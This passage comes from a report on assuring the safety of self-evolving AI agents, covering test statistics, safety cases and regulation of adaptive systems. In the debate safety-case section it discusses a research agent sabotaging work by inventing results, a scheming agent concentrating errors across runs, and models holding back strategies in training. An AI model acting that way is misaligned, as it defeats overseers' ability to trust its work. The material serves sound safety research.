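Faster computers have since made very long simulated tests practical for more systems. In the retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote that the main doubt may then shift from the number of tests to the test software, including the part that decides whether each result is correct. They also rejected the common reading that they had set a numerical limit for all software. What testing can show depends on the system and the budget, and testing for a rate of 1 overwrite in 10,000 tasks is feasible.

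### What an update does to old results

Suppose version 2 behaves differently from version 1 in at most a fraction $d$ of tasks. Whenever version 2 fails, either version 1 would have failed in the same way or the two versions behave differently. The failure rates therefore satisfy

$$p_2 \le p_1 + d.$$

If ten updates in a row each alter at most 0.1% of the agent's behaviour, the limit that 30,000 clean trials established for version 1 becomes

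$$0.0001 + 10 \times 0.001 = 0.0101$$

for version 11. The guaranteed limit has risen from 1 task in 10,000 to about 1 in 100, although each version behaves like its predecessor 99.9% of the time. Version 11 is probably much safer than that. The limit allows for the possibility that every altered behaviour is a failure, which the old trials cannot exclude because version 1 never behaved in those ways.

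Measuring $d$ by sampling takes twice as many runs as testing version 2 directly. To show that the two versions differ on at most 1 task in 10,000, the developer would have to run both on 30,000 tasks and find no difference. The bound is useful when she knows $d$ from another source, such as an analysis showing that the new code runs only in repositories with a certain type of file.

Language-model agents rarely have such clear boundaries. A new tool usually adds a description to the prompt for every task, and random sampling can make even two runs of the same version differ. The developer can ignore differences in wording and compare only which files each version writes to, which is enough to tell whether an overwrite occurred. But two versions will often write to different files while repairing the same fault, and then $d$ is too large for the bound to be useful.

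### When to keep old evidence and when to start again

Old results carry over fully if an update cannot affect whether the harm occurs. For example, if a check outside the agent's control has been proved to block every write outside the repository, the proof still holds when the agent gets a new prompt. The case is weaker if the developer has only tested the check. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) consider treating a car's accident rate as constant while its learned software changes, on the grounds that a simple safety system prevents most accidents. They call this a first approximation, because new driving software changes which errors the safety system has to catch. Similarly, version 12 of the coding agent might write file paths in a form that the developer never tested.

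Results carry over in part if an update affects only an identifiable group of tasks. Suppose it affects only repositories that contain spreadsheets, which make up 2% of the work, and the developer can accept an overall limit of 2 overwrites in 10,000 tasks. The old trials already limit the contribution of all the other tasks to 1 in 10,000. The spreadsheet tasks may contribute another 1 in 10,000, so they can fail at a rate of up to 0.5%, because $0.02 \times 0.005 = 0.0001$. She can show this with 600 clean spreadsheet tasks instead of 30,000 new tasks of every kind. (Each limit has 95% confidence, so the two together have at least 90%.)

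Testing has to start again when the agent moves to a different kind of work or when an update could affect any task, as with retrained weights, a different language model or a memory that the agent consults every time. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, treat a thoroughly retrained component or a move to another country as creating a new, unknown failure rate. Earlier results then help only if the assessor can justify a belief about how the old and new rates are related.

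According to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues showed how safe operation before a change can support a claim about safety afterwards, if the change is an improvement. Improvement is a large assumption for a self-evolving agent, because the rate of a rare harm can rise even when a statistical gate shows that the average score has risen.

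Testing every version from scratch takes many tasks but is possible for moderate limits on the failure rate. To claim with 95% confidence that all twenty versions fail at most once in 10,000 tasks on average, the developer can allow each test a 0.25% chance of error, which adds up to 5% over twenty tests. Each version then needs about 60,000 tasks without a failure, or 1.2 million in total. Candidates that fail the test also use up part of the 5%, so an agent that proposes many bad changes makes the testing longer. A candidate that appears after release can't be used until its test is finished.

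The developer can also treat a whole history as one trial. She starts from version 1, lets the agent work and update itself nineteen times, and records whether any version caused the harm. If she runs 300 independent histories and none contains a failure, she can conclude with 95% confidence that at most about 1% of such histories contain one. This limit covers versions nobody could have named in advance, and it holds even if the updates are large. However, it does not cover histories longer than those she ran, and 1% is a weak limit for a serious harm.

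### Using what is already known

The calculations so far use only the trial results. A developer usually has other reasons to expect an agent to be safe, such as a verified path check. Bayesian inference combines these reasons with the trial results. It starts from a prior, which assigns probabilities to the possible failure rates, and updates it as results come in.

An exact prior requires far more detail than anyone can justify, and when the data contain few or no failures, the invented details can determine the answer. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Strigini, Zhao and colleagues helped develop, needs only a partial statement of belief. For example, the assessor might say she is 90% sure the failure rate is at or below some goal. The method then uses whichever prior consistent with that statement leads to the least favourable conclusion.

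Zhao and colleagues apply this to Kalra and Paddock's example. An assessor is 90% sure that a car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers, and wants to be 95% sure that it is at least as safe as human drivers. When there have been no deaths, the least favourable prior gives a 90% probability to a car that is exactly 100 times safer, with a death rate $\epsilon$ of 1.09 in 10 billion miles. It gives the other 10% to a car only just worse than human drivers, with a rate $p$ of 1.09 in 100 million miles, because such a car is the hardest bad car to detect.

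1. Before the test, the odds in favour of the good car are 90 to 10, or 9 to 1.
2. A probability of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, so the test has to multiply the odds by 19/9, or about 2.1.
3. After $n$ miles without a death, the odds have grown by a factor of about $e^{n(p-\epsilon)}$.
4. This reaches 2.1 when $n$ is about 69 million.

The prior reduces the requirement from 275 million miles to 69 million. If the assessor is only 10% sure beforehand that the goal is met, the requirement rises to 476 million. For the coding agent, a 90% prior that it overwrites a file at most once in a million tasks would similarly reduce the requirement from 30,000 clean tasks to about 7,500.

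### What has to justify the prior

If an observer starts with a strong enough prior, failure-free trials add little to their confidence. Littlewood and Strigini describe an observer who wants to conclude, after 1,000 hours without failure, that a program has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure. The observer must already put that chance at 46% before the test, so the test raises it by only four percentage points.

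Zhao, Salako and colleagues suggest basing the prior on how many similar systems that passed the same checks later proved free of safety faults. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, if a method has succeeded in all $n$ earlier projects and nothing else is known, the probability that it succeeds next time is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. A 90% prior therefore requires eight successes in a row. For the coding agent, a success would mean an earlier agent that failed at most once in a million tasks, and confirming this by testing would take about 3 million failure-free tasks per agent. The earlier agents would also have to be similar to the new one, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure similarity for software.

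The language model itself gives little basis for a strong prior. Assessors of conventional safety software sometimes assign a probability that a program has no faults at all, but Bensalem and colleagues doubt that this can work for learned models, because failures in these models are too easy to find. A small, conventional program that checks file paths is a better candidate for such a prior. If the agent cannot alter that program, the prior may also hold after updates. A prior based on a review of version 1's tools applies only while the agent keeps those tools.

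The assessor must not count evidence twice. If she adopted the 90% prior because of 10,000 simulated tasks, she cannot include those tasks among the 7,500 failure-free ones. The tasks may also be correlated. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends the method to that case by letting an assessor state how confident she is that one failure makes another more or less likely.

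### Testing dangerous cases more often

Random sampling wastes most of its effort on tasks in which nothing could go wrong. Importance sampling tests the dangerous cases more often than they occur, then gives each result a weight to correct for this:

$$\text{weight} = \frac{\text{share of such cases in real use}}{\text{share of such cases in the test}}.$$

Suppose 1 bug report in 1,000 mentions a file outside the repository. The developer makes half of her 10,000 test reports mention such a file, and the agent overwrites the file in 50 of those 5,000 tasks. Each of these failures has a weight of $0.001/0.5 = 0.002$. The estimated failure rate is $50 \times 0.002 / 10{,}000$, or 1 in 100,000. An ordinary sample of 10,000 tasks would probably have contained no failures.

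The estimate is accurate only if the weights match real use. If such reports actually make up 1% of real use, the true rate is ten times the estimate, and the test results would not reveal the error. Before release, the developer has to estimate the share from another source, such as the bug reports that human programmers received.

The other 5,000 tasks had no failures, but by the $3/n$ rule the agent could also still fail in up to 0.06% of ordinary tasks, which is 60 times the low estimate. Importance sampling measures a danger that the developer already suspects and provides little evidence about others.

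When a second language model plays the customer, the developer can calculate weights for whole messages. She instructs the model to write troublesome bug reports, then weights each report by dividing its probability under ordinary instructions by its probability under the instructions she used. In a long message, small differences at each word multiply, so a few messages can end up with nearly all the weight, and the estimate then depends on only those tests. The estimate also applies to simulated customers, who may write differently from real ones.

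### Searching for failures

In a deliberate search, testers drop the weights and look for failures by any available means. Attackers, automated programs or other language models can try thousands of variations and pursue whatever comes closest to causing harm. Das and colleagues recently searched this way for tests that a self-changing assistant would fail. The failure rates from such a search do not estimate how often the assistant would fail in ordinary use.

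A search for failures that finds none is harder to interpret than a random sample with no failures. The $3/n$ rule does not apply, because the attempts are neither independent nor representative. Failures may be rare, or the search may have been poor. The developer can test the search by planting a few known faults and counting how many it finds, although real faults may be harder to find than the ones she thought to plant.

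A search can still make importance sampling more useful. Once the search shows that a file path in a bug report can trigger an overwrite, the developer can measure how common such reports are and how often the agent fails on them.

Bensalem and colleagues recommend searching for failures and using them to improve the system, then estimating its reliability statistically once the improvements level off. The order matters because every repair creates a new version. If the developer runs her 30,000 failure-free tasks first and then repairs a fault that a search uncovered, her results come from a version she no longer plans to release.

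## How separate pieces of evidence combine into a safety argument

A developer who has a proof about file paths, thousands of clean test runs and a record of failed attacks still has to show that together they support her safety claim. Engineers in nuclear power, aerospace and other industries do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

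### The parts of a safety case

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote safety-case templates for autonomous systems, describe the parts as follows:

- A claim is a statement about the system that can be true or false. Broad claims usually divide into subclaims.
- Evidence is factual material, such as a proof or a set of test results.
- An argument explains why the evidence or the subclaims justify the claim.
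- An assumption is a claim that the developer treats as true without justifying it.
- A defeater is a reason why the claim might lack support. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, and an undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports it.

A log showing version 9 of the coding agent overwriting a colleague's file rebuts the claim that the agent never does so. If the developer instead learns that her test program ignores shell commands, this undercuts the claim, because the clean results no longer show that the agent is safe, though it may still be.

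Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) argue in *Assurance 2.0* that each step of the argument should be deductive wherever possible, so that true subclaims guarantee the claim above them. A developer who divides a claim into parts therefore needs a side claim that the list of parts is complete and that whatever holds for each part holds for the whole.

They also ask whether the evidence can tell a claim from its opposite. Let $p$ be the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and $q$ the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. One measure they describe gives the evidence a weight of

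$$\frac{p-q}{p+q}.$$

Suppose a simulated attack campaign would fail 99% of the time against a resistant agent and 90% of the time against a vulnerable one. If the campaign fails, that failure has a weight of only 0.05 as evidence that the agent is resistant. If better attackers would fail only 10% of the time against a vulnerable agent, and still 99% of the time against a resistant one, the weight is 0.82. Bloomfield and Rushby generally prefer rough judgements such as "low" or "high" to exact numbers.

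Engineers may have checked the program that judges test results, but only on the previous version of a system whose requirements have since changed slightly. Without further information, that check provides no evidence about the changed requirements. This example applies well to self-evolving agents.

### A small case for the coding agent

The developer's main claim is that no version from 1 to 20 deletes or overwrites files outside its repository in more than 1 task in 10,000. The earlier example claim excluded hostile instructions, but she now includes them because strangers can write bug reports. The agent can reach the disk through its editing tool or through shell commands.

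| Subclaim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The editing tool never writes outside the repository | An output contract whose proof covers every permitted change | A path leads where it appears to lead, so there are no symbolic links |
| On ordinary tasks, shell commands stay within the limit in every accepted version | A statistical gate that requires 60,000 fresh tasks without an overwrite | The tasks resemble real use, and the counter catches every overwrite |
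| On hostile bug reports, shell commands also stay within the limit | Simulated attacks, none of which succeeded | The simulated attackers are as skilled as real ones, and the agent behaves as it would outside the simulation |

The case also needs a side claim that the agent has no other route to the disk. A self-evolving agent could make that claim false by writing a tool in version 12 that opens files directly. The developer can have the sandbox block every other route, but must then add evidence that the block works. Responding to a good defeater like this one often improves both the system and its case.

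The third row is the weakest because an unsuccessful search for attacks doesn't establish a failure rate. The developer should mark that step as a gap in the deduction.

### Why confidence does not add up

Suppose she is 95% confident in each of the three subclaims and in the side claim, and the main claim needs all four to be true. If the four are independent, her confidence in the main claim should be $0.95^4$, or about 81%. If she doesn't know how they are related, she can add up the four 5% doubts. The chance that at least one of the four is false is at most 20%, so her confidence in the main claim should be at least 80%.

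Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied both methods to part of a safety case about cyberattacks. That part had only seven components, but each needed 99.3% confidence for the whole to reach 95%. They expect such confidence to be very hard to justify when it depends on judgements about future events, and a full safety case has many more components. (They state that the sum of the doubts is exact when the doubts are independent. It is exact only if no two of them can be justified at once, but it remains a valid upper limit.)

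A developer can gain confidence in a claim by giving two arguments for it, since only one has to be sound. If each has a 10% chance of being flawed and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 1%.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is the probability of harm if the calculation's argument is sound. Let $c$ be the calculated risk, $f$ the chance that the argument is flawed, and $h$ the risk of harm if it is. The full risk $R$ is then

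$$R = (1-f)\,c + f\,h.$$

Suppose a developer calculates a risk of one in a million. There is a one-in-a-thousand chance that her argument is flawed, and if it is, the risk is 1%. Then

$$R = 0.999 \times 0.000001 + 0.001 \times 0.01 \approx 0.000011,$$

or about 11 in a million. Ten of the eleven come from the possible flaw. If she refined the calculation until it gave one in a billion, the total would still be about 10 in a million.

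Ord and colleagues divide the possible flaws into errors of theory, model and calculation. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory, but their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. The explosion released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8.

A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw may be optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals, and many flaws never lead to a retraction. They also examine a particle collider safety report that put the risk of creating a dangerous form of matter below 2 in a billion per year. If each of the argument's roughly 30 steps had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have about a 0.3% chance of containing an error.

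The collider had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom found a flaw in its safety report. The report had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but any observers in a more dangerous universe would also live on a planet that had survived. Their corrected estimate of the risk was below one in a trillion per year, so in this case the flaw had not hidden a danger.

The most uncertain number in the formula is the risk if the argument is flawed, and Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what it should be. Lowering it from 1% to 0.01% in the example reduces the total risk from 11 in a million to 1.1 in a million.

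The problem is less serious for larger risks. With a calculated limit of 1 in 10,000, the original figures for the flaw add only 1 in 100,000. But a safety case as new as the coding agent's might well have a 10% chance of a serious flaw. If such a flaw would raise the chance of an overwrite to 1% per task, the overall chance is about 11 in 10,000, eleven times the limit.

### Tests that share a weakness

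A second argument reduces this problem only if it would still hold if the first failed. Ord and colleagues praise a later study of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider for meeting this condition. The study argued that any black holes would quickly decay, and that even if they did not, the fast-growing kind would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still observe.

Tests of an agent often lack this separation. Suppose two tests each have a 10% chance of passing a dangerous version. If they are independent, both pass it 1% of the time. Now suppose both use the same program to count overwrites, and there is a 5% chance that the program cannot detect the relevant kind. Each test must then have about a 5.3% chance of missing the danger when the counter works, to give 10% overall. The chance that both miss it is

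$$0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.053^2 \approx 0.053.$$

This is more than five times the independent figure. A third test with the same counter would reduce it only to about 5.0%. The developer would gain more by changing how one test detects an overwrite, for example by comparing copies of the whole disk before and after each task.

A shared simulator causes the same problem. If the simulated repositories contain no symbolic links, neither the ordinary tasks nor the attacks can reveal an overwrite that depends on one. The proof in the first row of the table also assumes there are no such links, so a single false assumption undermines both the proof and the simulation, even though they seem very different as evidence.

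### Updates that are safe only separately

Updates that are safe individually can also be unsafe together. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* with updates to an agent's memory, prompts, skills and tools. In their example, one update adds Bob to a group that may use the bank accounts in the agent's memory, and another adds a bank account to that memory. Neither update alone gives Bob access to the account, but together they do.

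The researchers combined four existing self-improvement methods in one agent built on the language model Qwen3-32B. They used no updates written by attackers. For each pair of updates, they ran the agent with neither update, with each one alone and with both. A pair qualified only if the agent was safe in the first three configurations and each update preserved the agent's usefulness. They counted a failure only if evidence from the run itself, such as tool calls, also showed that the harm arose from the combination.

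| Benchmark | Qualifying pairs | Unsafe together | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, banking tasks | 157 | 22 | 14.0% |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 11 | 2 | 18.2% |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,243 | 19 | 1.5% |

They also found 18 sets of three updates that were unsafe together, even though each update was safe alone and in every pair. Of these, 15 were among the 138 qualifying sets on AgentDojo and 3 were among the 578 on Agent Security Bench.

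The study covers one language model, and the proportions it reports depend heavily on how the researchers chose the pairs, so they do not predict how often another agent's updates will clash. The study does show that individually safe updates can produce an unsafe agent in practice, even without an attacker. In Bloomfield and Rushby's terms, the side claim that safety carries over from the updates to the whole agent is therefore false.

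Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. With 20 stored items in each of three components, there are 1,200 pairs and 8,000 sets of three that take items from different components. One more item adds 440 combinations. Zhang, Liu and colleagues instead built a monitor that records which items may interact and checks a combination when a task activates it, before the agent acts. The monitor checked 20% to 34% of proposed actions, and the failure rate fell to at most 1.27%. A developer who relied on this monitor would need a further subclaim that it recognises the dangerous combinations. A language model helps select which combinations the monitor checks, so that subclaim would need its own evidence.

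### Keeping the case current

Every update to a self-evolving agent can make part of its safety case out of date. Abeywickrama and colleagues propose sorting the claims into valid, invalid and uncertain after each change. Applying this to the coding agent's evidence might give the following results.

| Change | Contract proof | Gate's test results | Simulated attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent saves a new note in memory | Valid | Uncertain | Uncertain |
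| The agent adds a tool with its own access to the disk | Valid for the old tool only | Invalid | Invalid |
| The provider changes the language model | Valid | Invalid | Invalid |
| Users start sending a different kind of work | Valid | Invalid | Uncertain |
| The developer finds a fault in the overwrite counter | Valid | Invalid | Invalid |

The developer then decides whether each invalid or uncertain claim needs a new proof, a new simulation or a manual review. Abeywickrama and colleagues propose setting priorities by each claim's importance and the cost of new evidence, and giving each renewed claim a new version number. They have built only the design-time part. Their software regenerates the written argument when certain formal models or their results change, but this does not show that the argument is still a good one.

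To use such a table, the developer has to know what changed. She may not always know, because, as *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* notes, an outside provider may update a language model without notice. She can keep a record of each version's model, prompts, tools and memory, and run a fixed set of tasks on the old and new versions. If they write to different files, she can use that difference to identify which claims to re-examine. She should compare each new version with both its immediate predecessor and the last version that had full evidence, so that small differences do not build up unnoticed.

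After release, observations can also raise or lower confidence. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, link a claim to a measurement with a threshold, such as the share of traffic cones that a car's detector misses. After $r$ observations within the threshold and $s$ violations, they divide opinion about the measurement into three parts that add up to 1:

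$$\text{belief} = \frac{r}{r+s+2}, \qquad \text{disbelief} = \frac{s}{r+s+2}, \qquad \text{uncertainty} = \frac{2}{r+s+2}.$$

After 998 good observations and no violations, belief in the claim is 99.8%. One violation would lower it only to 99.7%, which may be too small a response to a safety warning. The method therefore adds a penalty that moves belief to disbelief, so confidence that grew slowly during good performance falls at once after a violation. This deliberately departs from ordinary Bayesian updating, so the result is better read as an alarm level than as the probability that the claim is true.

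Herd and colleagues demonstrated the method in a driving simulator. The method assumes that successive periods of observation are independent, which may not be true of an agent with memory. The developer also has to make her first decision before release, when none of these observations exist.

### A case in which theory carries the weight

Tests support most of the claims in the coding agent's safety case. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), Buhl, Pfau and two colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute outline a case that would rely mainly on a theory of training. They consider an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by inventing results. The agent is slightly more capable than the people checking it, so they can't reliably judge its work directly.

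The proposed training uses debate. One copy of the model, the prover, divides its answer into subclaims, and another, the estimator, assigns a probability to each. A model that imitates human judges settles the final points, and training rewards the copies accordingly. The safety case then makes four claims:

1. Training has taught both copies to play the debate game about as well as possible.
2. When both play that well, the answers are wrong in at most a small share of cases.
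3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate below a set limit.
4. An agent with that error rate cannot cause unacceptable harm in this setting.

Theory matters most for the second claim. Buhl and colleagues imagine a process that writes out every possible argument and counterargument and has judges assess every branch. This process would be far too slow to run, but they assume it would usually reach the truth. They want a mathematical proof that a good debate, which follows only one branch, gives nearly the same answers.

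Updates to the agent are a safeguard in the third claim, because further training is meant to correct any drift. The same training could also weaken the fourth claim by making the agent more capable, so that it needs fewer bad actions to do harm.

Suppose an agent works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and returns a research paper, after which the data centre is reset. It takes 1,000 actions per run with an error rate of 0.1%, and sabotage needs 10 bad actions in one run. If errors are independent, the chance that a run contains that many is about 1 in 9 million. But a scheming agent could concentrate its errors in a few runs. With the same average of one error per run, as many as one run in ten could contain 10 errors, so the error rate alone does not justify the 1 in 9 million figure.

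Even with the theory complete, the case would depend on facts about real models and people that nobody has yet established:

- The copies do not hold back winning strategies to keep training from reinforcing them. Buhl and colleagues know of no reliable way to guarantee this.
- Practical training methods can find the best way to play, and do so in a realistic amount of time.
- A dishonest copy cannot win with an argument whose flaw is too hard for either copy to find. Buhl and colleagues hoped that their version of debate, unpublished at the time, would prevent this.
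- Human judges, and the model that imitates them, do not make systematic errors on the relevant questions.
- Small changes in the estimated probabilities do not alter the answer. Where they would, this version of debate should give no answer, which is safe but not useful.
- Resetting the data centre prevents separate runs from coordinating.

Experiments had given only limited support by then. Debate had improved judges' accuracy when the debaters had information that the judges lacked, but had not done so when the debaters had little or no such advantage. Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument "is not strong with current techniques". The sketch still helps researchers plan, because it shows which missing results would strengthen the argument.

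### The criticism of safety cases

A safety case is usually written by people who want to release the system, which invites confirmation bias, the habit of reading evidence as support for what one already believes. Barrett and colleagues warn that a developer could test for a dangerous ability with tasks unlikely to bring it out. The safety case might then reach the wrong conclusion even if every result in it were accurate.

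Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, add that safety cases for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, depart from the established practice they borrow from. In other industries, engineers develop the safety case from the start of design until the system is retired. Frontier AI safety cases concentrate on the decision to deploy and on tests of a finished model. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aircraft, which are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development rather than because they survived their tests.

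They also find gaps in the reasoning. One published template uses evidence to directly support the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, without explaining why that evidence is sufficient. They warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a formality that approves a decision already made. They credit the researchers with rigorous testing methods and do not accuse them of intending this.

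Their point about the whole life of a system applies especially to self-evolving agents, which continue their own development after release. A safety case that covers only the release decision may be out of date by the first update. Buhl and colleagues' sketch partly avoids this criticism because it covers training and continued changes during use, but most of what it needs for those parts does not exist yet.

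Independent review is the most direct protection against bias. Barrett and colleagues recommend that the team attack its own case first, followed by colleagues who did not work on it, and then outsiders. They cite a missile defence system in which external reviewers found a risk of accidental launch. They compare the process to a trial and suggest that the two sides' opposing biases largely cancel out. This is too hopeful if reviewers see only the evidence the developer chose to collect, or share the developer's blind spots.

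Bloomfield and Rushby also propose that someone write a countercase, a full argument that the main claim is false. For the coding agent, the person writing it might look for a series of updates that are each acceptable alone but end in an overwrite. That search would probably have shown that the clean-up tool and the memory of file paths were dangerous together, which a reviewer checking one update at a time could miss.

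Graded confidence would replace a simple verdict of "safe" with a statement of how much doubt remains. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes one method, which is to report how many of the known defeaters the developer has resolved. According to the paper, resolving a defeater should raise confidence, but the method doesn't specify by how much. Barrett and colleagues tried using language models instead of a panel of experts to estimate probabilities. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce, though not necessarily more accurate.

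*Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) holds that no single measurement can capture confidence in a case. For example, a developer who has resolved 18 of 20 defeaters (doubts about the case) could add 80 trivial ones, resolve them all and report 98 of 100, with the two serious ones still unresolved.

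## What regulators and developers require before relying on a safety claim

A regulator usually decides whether to accept the safety case for a medical device or an aircraft, while the company that built a new language model usually decides whether to accept its own. Their rules can usefully be compared by asking which changes the developer may make, what evidence it must provide beforehand, who checks that evidence, and what triggers a new assessment.

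### Medical devices: approving changes in advance

American law normally requires the manufacturer of a medical device to apply again to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. The maker of an AI device that improves with new data might have to apply every few months. In December 2022, Congress wrote an alternative into law, the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer's application for the device describes future changes and the tests each change must pass. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

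FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides such a plan into three parts, which FDA's 2025 edition keeps:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance the manufacturer expects from it.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It includes pass marks fixed in advance.
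- The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, the ways the changes affect one another, and their cumulative effect. This is where a manufacturer should catch updates that are safe only separately.

One of the agency's hypothetical examples is a hospital monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient's vital signs become unstable. Its plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms if the monitor's sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original device's. A retrained model that meets both conditions can go straight into use. In a second scenario, the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer has to apply again before advertising this ability, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions.

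To guard against bio-creep, the FDA recommends comparing each new version of a device with both the original and the version just before it. Some manufacturers gain clearance by showing that their device is equivalent to an existing one. By law, they must compare their device with the existing one as it was before any changes made under the existing device's plan. A changed version can be used for this comparison only after the FDA has cleared it in a later application.

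The manufacturer must not release a version that fails its tests. It may repeat a test if it finds that the failure was unrelated to the plan. This exception is sensible if a computer crashed, but a manufacturer could misuse it to keep testing until it gets a lucky result. The agency asks how the manufacturer will prevent bias when it reuses test data, but does not ask for an error budget covering the whole sequence of changes.

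The FDA reviews the plan, while the manufacturer runs the later tests and keeps the results, which nobody outside the company has to see before an update reaches patients. Any significant change that is not in the plan, or that departs from its protocol, probably requires a new application. So does a change to the plan itself, much as Wu and colleagues require a separate argument for changing their evaluator. The guidance is not legally binding, but departing from an authorised plan can make the device unlawful to sell, and the agency may seek to have it seized.

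Manufacturers already use these plans. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease. The updated version had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original and perform no worse than it in each patient subgroup. No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets.

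### What a plan for the coding agent could cover

The FDA recommends that a plan contain only a limited number of specific changes, each of which the manufacturer can verify and validate. The changes must keep the device within its intended use. The agency will consider plans for software to make changes automatically, and suggests that manufacturers set boundaries on such updates. It also allows for changes that differ between hospitals or patients. *AEGIS*, a 2026 paper on governing adaptive medical AI, reports that in practice manufacturers generally lock their models once on the market and make only controlled changes.

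Suppose the developer of the coding agent had to write a plan of this kind. She could include retraining on new repair tasks, with a fixed test for overwritten files, and letting the agent save notes in a set format that cannot contain file paths. But she could not include "write any tool that helps", because she doesn't know which test would show that an unknown tool is safe. The clean-up tool in version 12 would therefore need a new application. Diemert and Weber's water heater has the same limit.

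Generative AI makes it harder to list the possible changes in advance. Medical devices that use it accept open-ended requests and may change through a new prompt or an update to another company's model. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how it should regulate these devices. According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency is considering an approach based on how clinicians qualify. A device would first pass benchmarks of its knowledge and safety. The manufacturer would then confirm its performance under realistic conditions, for example on old patient records or in shadow deployment, where the device runs alongside normal care without affecting it.

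The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for more monitoring afterwards, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), but it has not committed to doing so. This change would require better monitoring than now exists. *AEGIS* points out that the FDA's database of adverse events cannot capture a gradual decline in performance, because such a decline is not a reportable event.

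### Aircraft and cars

In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calls for separate methods of assuring learned AI, which is static in use, and learning AI, which keeps adapting. A manufacturer can establish the safety of a learned system during design and validation, according to the roadmap's text in Urban Air Mobility News. The FAA warns that a learning system may adapt in ways that weaken its original safety, in a passage quoted by Military & Aerospace Electronics.

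The roadmap is a plan for developing methods, so it does not give manufacturers a route to certifying an aircraft system that learns in service. The FAA suggests first gaining experience in experimental aircraft and small drones, without trying to provide the assurance that airliners need. These flights would be deployment experiments, but with much less at stake than a passenger flight.

European aviation has taken a similar approach. The 2024 guidance on machine learning from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) covers models that have finished learning before approval, and leaves online learning for later. SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE have been writing a joint standard, ARP6983, on certifying machine-learned components in aircraft. It was still a draft in 2025, and it too concentrates on models trained before use. An aircraft manufacturer can retrain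 such a model on the ground and seek approval for the result. Each version then has its own version claim, so nobody needs a sequence claim, but no version can enter service until someone has assessed it.

For self-driving vehicles, the voluntary standard UL 4600, whose drafting Koopman led, requires a safety case and an independent assessment of it. The standard lists many hazards and questions that the case must address, but sets no maximum accident rate. After release, the developer must track measurements that could show a claim in the case to be false, and revise the case when the vehicle or its surroundings change.

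The European Union's binding type-approval rules for fully automated driving, Regulation 2022/1426, allow a manufacturer to use simulation as evidence only if it shows that its simulation tools are credible for that purpose. The manufacturer has to compare simulation results with physical tests and describe the remaining uncertainty, much as the V&V 40 standard requires for medical models. A national approval authority checks the evidence. Under a separate UN regulation on software updates, the manufacturer must determine whether each update affects anything the authority approved. If it does, the manufacturer must go back to the authority before releasing the update.

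### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has explicit rules for systems that continue to learn after release. Before selling a system that the Act classes as high-risk, the developer must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. The developer must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification, which is a change that the developer did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Changes that the developer defined in advance and recorded in the technical documentation do not count as substantial modifications.

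This exception resembles an FDA plan but is much less detailed. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not state how precisely a developer must define the changes in advance. A developer could write "the agent may update its memory," which might cover almost anything, or "the agent may save notes in this format after passing this test," which an assessor could check. Until regulators or courts settle the question, two developers with the same agent could reach opposite conclusions about whether an updated version needs a new assessment.

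If a system continues to learn, the Act also requires its developer to limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the system's later inputs. This requirement addresses one way an adaptive agent can get worse, but it does not set a permitted failure rate.

| Rules | Changes allowed | What the developer must show first | Who checks | What triggers a new assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
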